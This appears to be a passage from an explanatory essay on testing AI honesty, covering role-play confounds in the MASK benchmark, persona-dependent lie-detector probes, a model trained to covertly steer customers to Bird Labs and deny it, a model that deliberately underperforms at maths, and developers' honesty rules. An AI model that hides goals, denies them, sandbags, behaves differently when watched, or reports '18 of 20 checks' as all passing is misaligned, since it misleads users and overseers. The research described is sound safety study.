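Role-play makes all these tests harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, in which the model plays a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice the way a novelist would. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been playing a part, like an actor on stage, rather than lying.

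Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever wrote such a prompt. For the MASK prompts it very often guessed an AI researcher, in many cases one working on safety, but it rarely did so for prompts from real users. An evaluator may therefore learn little from the scenario about how Gemini would treat a real president, because Gemini may have taken it for fiction, a test or both. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question could itself have made Gemini suspicious.

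Some prompts seem to change what a model believes. After the MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, the statement is false but may not be a lie, because Gemini may believe it.

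The same uncertainty affects probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is a practical choice, since the flat-earther's false answers misinform a user who believes them, whatever the model's reasons for giving them.

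The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.90 on the model Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that it always rates lies as more suspicious than true answers and 0.5 is chance. But every lie came from a persona and every true answer from the ordinary assistant, so the probe could have scored well by recognising the personas. When von Klinski and colleagues put the true and false answers under the same persona prompt, the score fell to 0.33, which means the probe tended to rate the true answers as more suspicious than the lies.

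One likely reason is that a model told to play a flat-earther disobeys its instructions when it says the Earth is round. A probe trained on models that normally have to be honest may learn to detect disobedience instead of falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The probe scored 0.14 on questions like this, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful.

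They then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. The new probe scored 0.98 even when both answers were given under the same persona. But disobedience can't be the whole explanation, because on another model, Gemma 4, the older probe did almost perfectly on the bracket test and still scored only 0.17 with the personas.

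A hidden goal can also depend on which persona is active. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free-tier customers. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers, but only 2% when a free-tier customer asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense believe that it has no such goal. An evaluator who questioned only that persona could hear a sincere denial from a model that still misleads business customers.

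A similar problem may explain their weakest result. One model had learned to do badly at maths questions in English, and the probe scored only 63% on the model's denials. The score rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of this behaviour. Without the example, the model may not have had access to information about its habit.

### Developers' rules for honest answers

Some of the rules that developers publish for their models apply directly to trap questions. Anthropic's constitution, published in 2026, sets out the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, and it tells Claude not to create false impressions, even with technically true statements or selective framing. Bronston's reply about his company's Swiss bank account would break this rule, although the Supreme Court held that it wasn't perjury. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also tells models by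 default not to mislead users, whether by saying something false or by deliberately leaving out information that would materially change the user's understanding.

Both documents allow a model to refuse openly. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can decline to answer but should generally avoid being deliberately vague. The Model Spec lets a model keep certain instructions confidential and says a refusal shouldn't reveal what they contain. To avoid revealing anything, a model, like the police press officer, would have to refuse in much the same way whatever the answer was.

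Under the constitution, Claude should also behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. OpenAI's category of oversight gaming covers much of what such a rule forbids. Anthropic tests how well its models follow the constitution, and honesty is one of the 15 measures. But a model that recognised those tests could do well on them without following the constitution elsewhere.

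A model can follow all of these rules and still consider what the questioner is thinking. Suppose a programmer asks a model to run 20 checks on some software, and it can run only 18, all of which pass. If he asks how it went and the model says, "Every check I ran passed," that is true, but he will probably conclude that all 20 passed. A model that predicts this misunderstanding can prevent it by saying, "18 passed, and I couldn't run the other two." The job candidate did the same when she said that two firms were still deciding.

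The model could use the same ability to infer that the programmer is in a hurry and hopes to hear that everything passed. The rules let this affect how the model phrases its answer, but not whether it mentions the two missing checks. Suspecting a test shouldn't affect whether it mentions them either. The model could say that the request looks like a test and still report the checks accurately.

The hardest questions are about the model itself. If an evaluator asks, "Would you behave differently if nobody were watching?", she hopes to hear a flat no, but a deceptive model would also say no. An honest model may not know the answer. The Bird Labs model, for example, behaved differently with different customers and may have been unaware of it. An honest model could say that it expects to behave the same way but can't verify this. The evaluator may find that evasive, as readers did with the innocent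 museum visitor, so the model could also explain why it can't be sure and suggest comparing its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.
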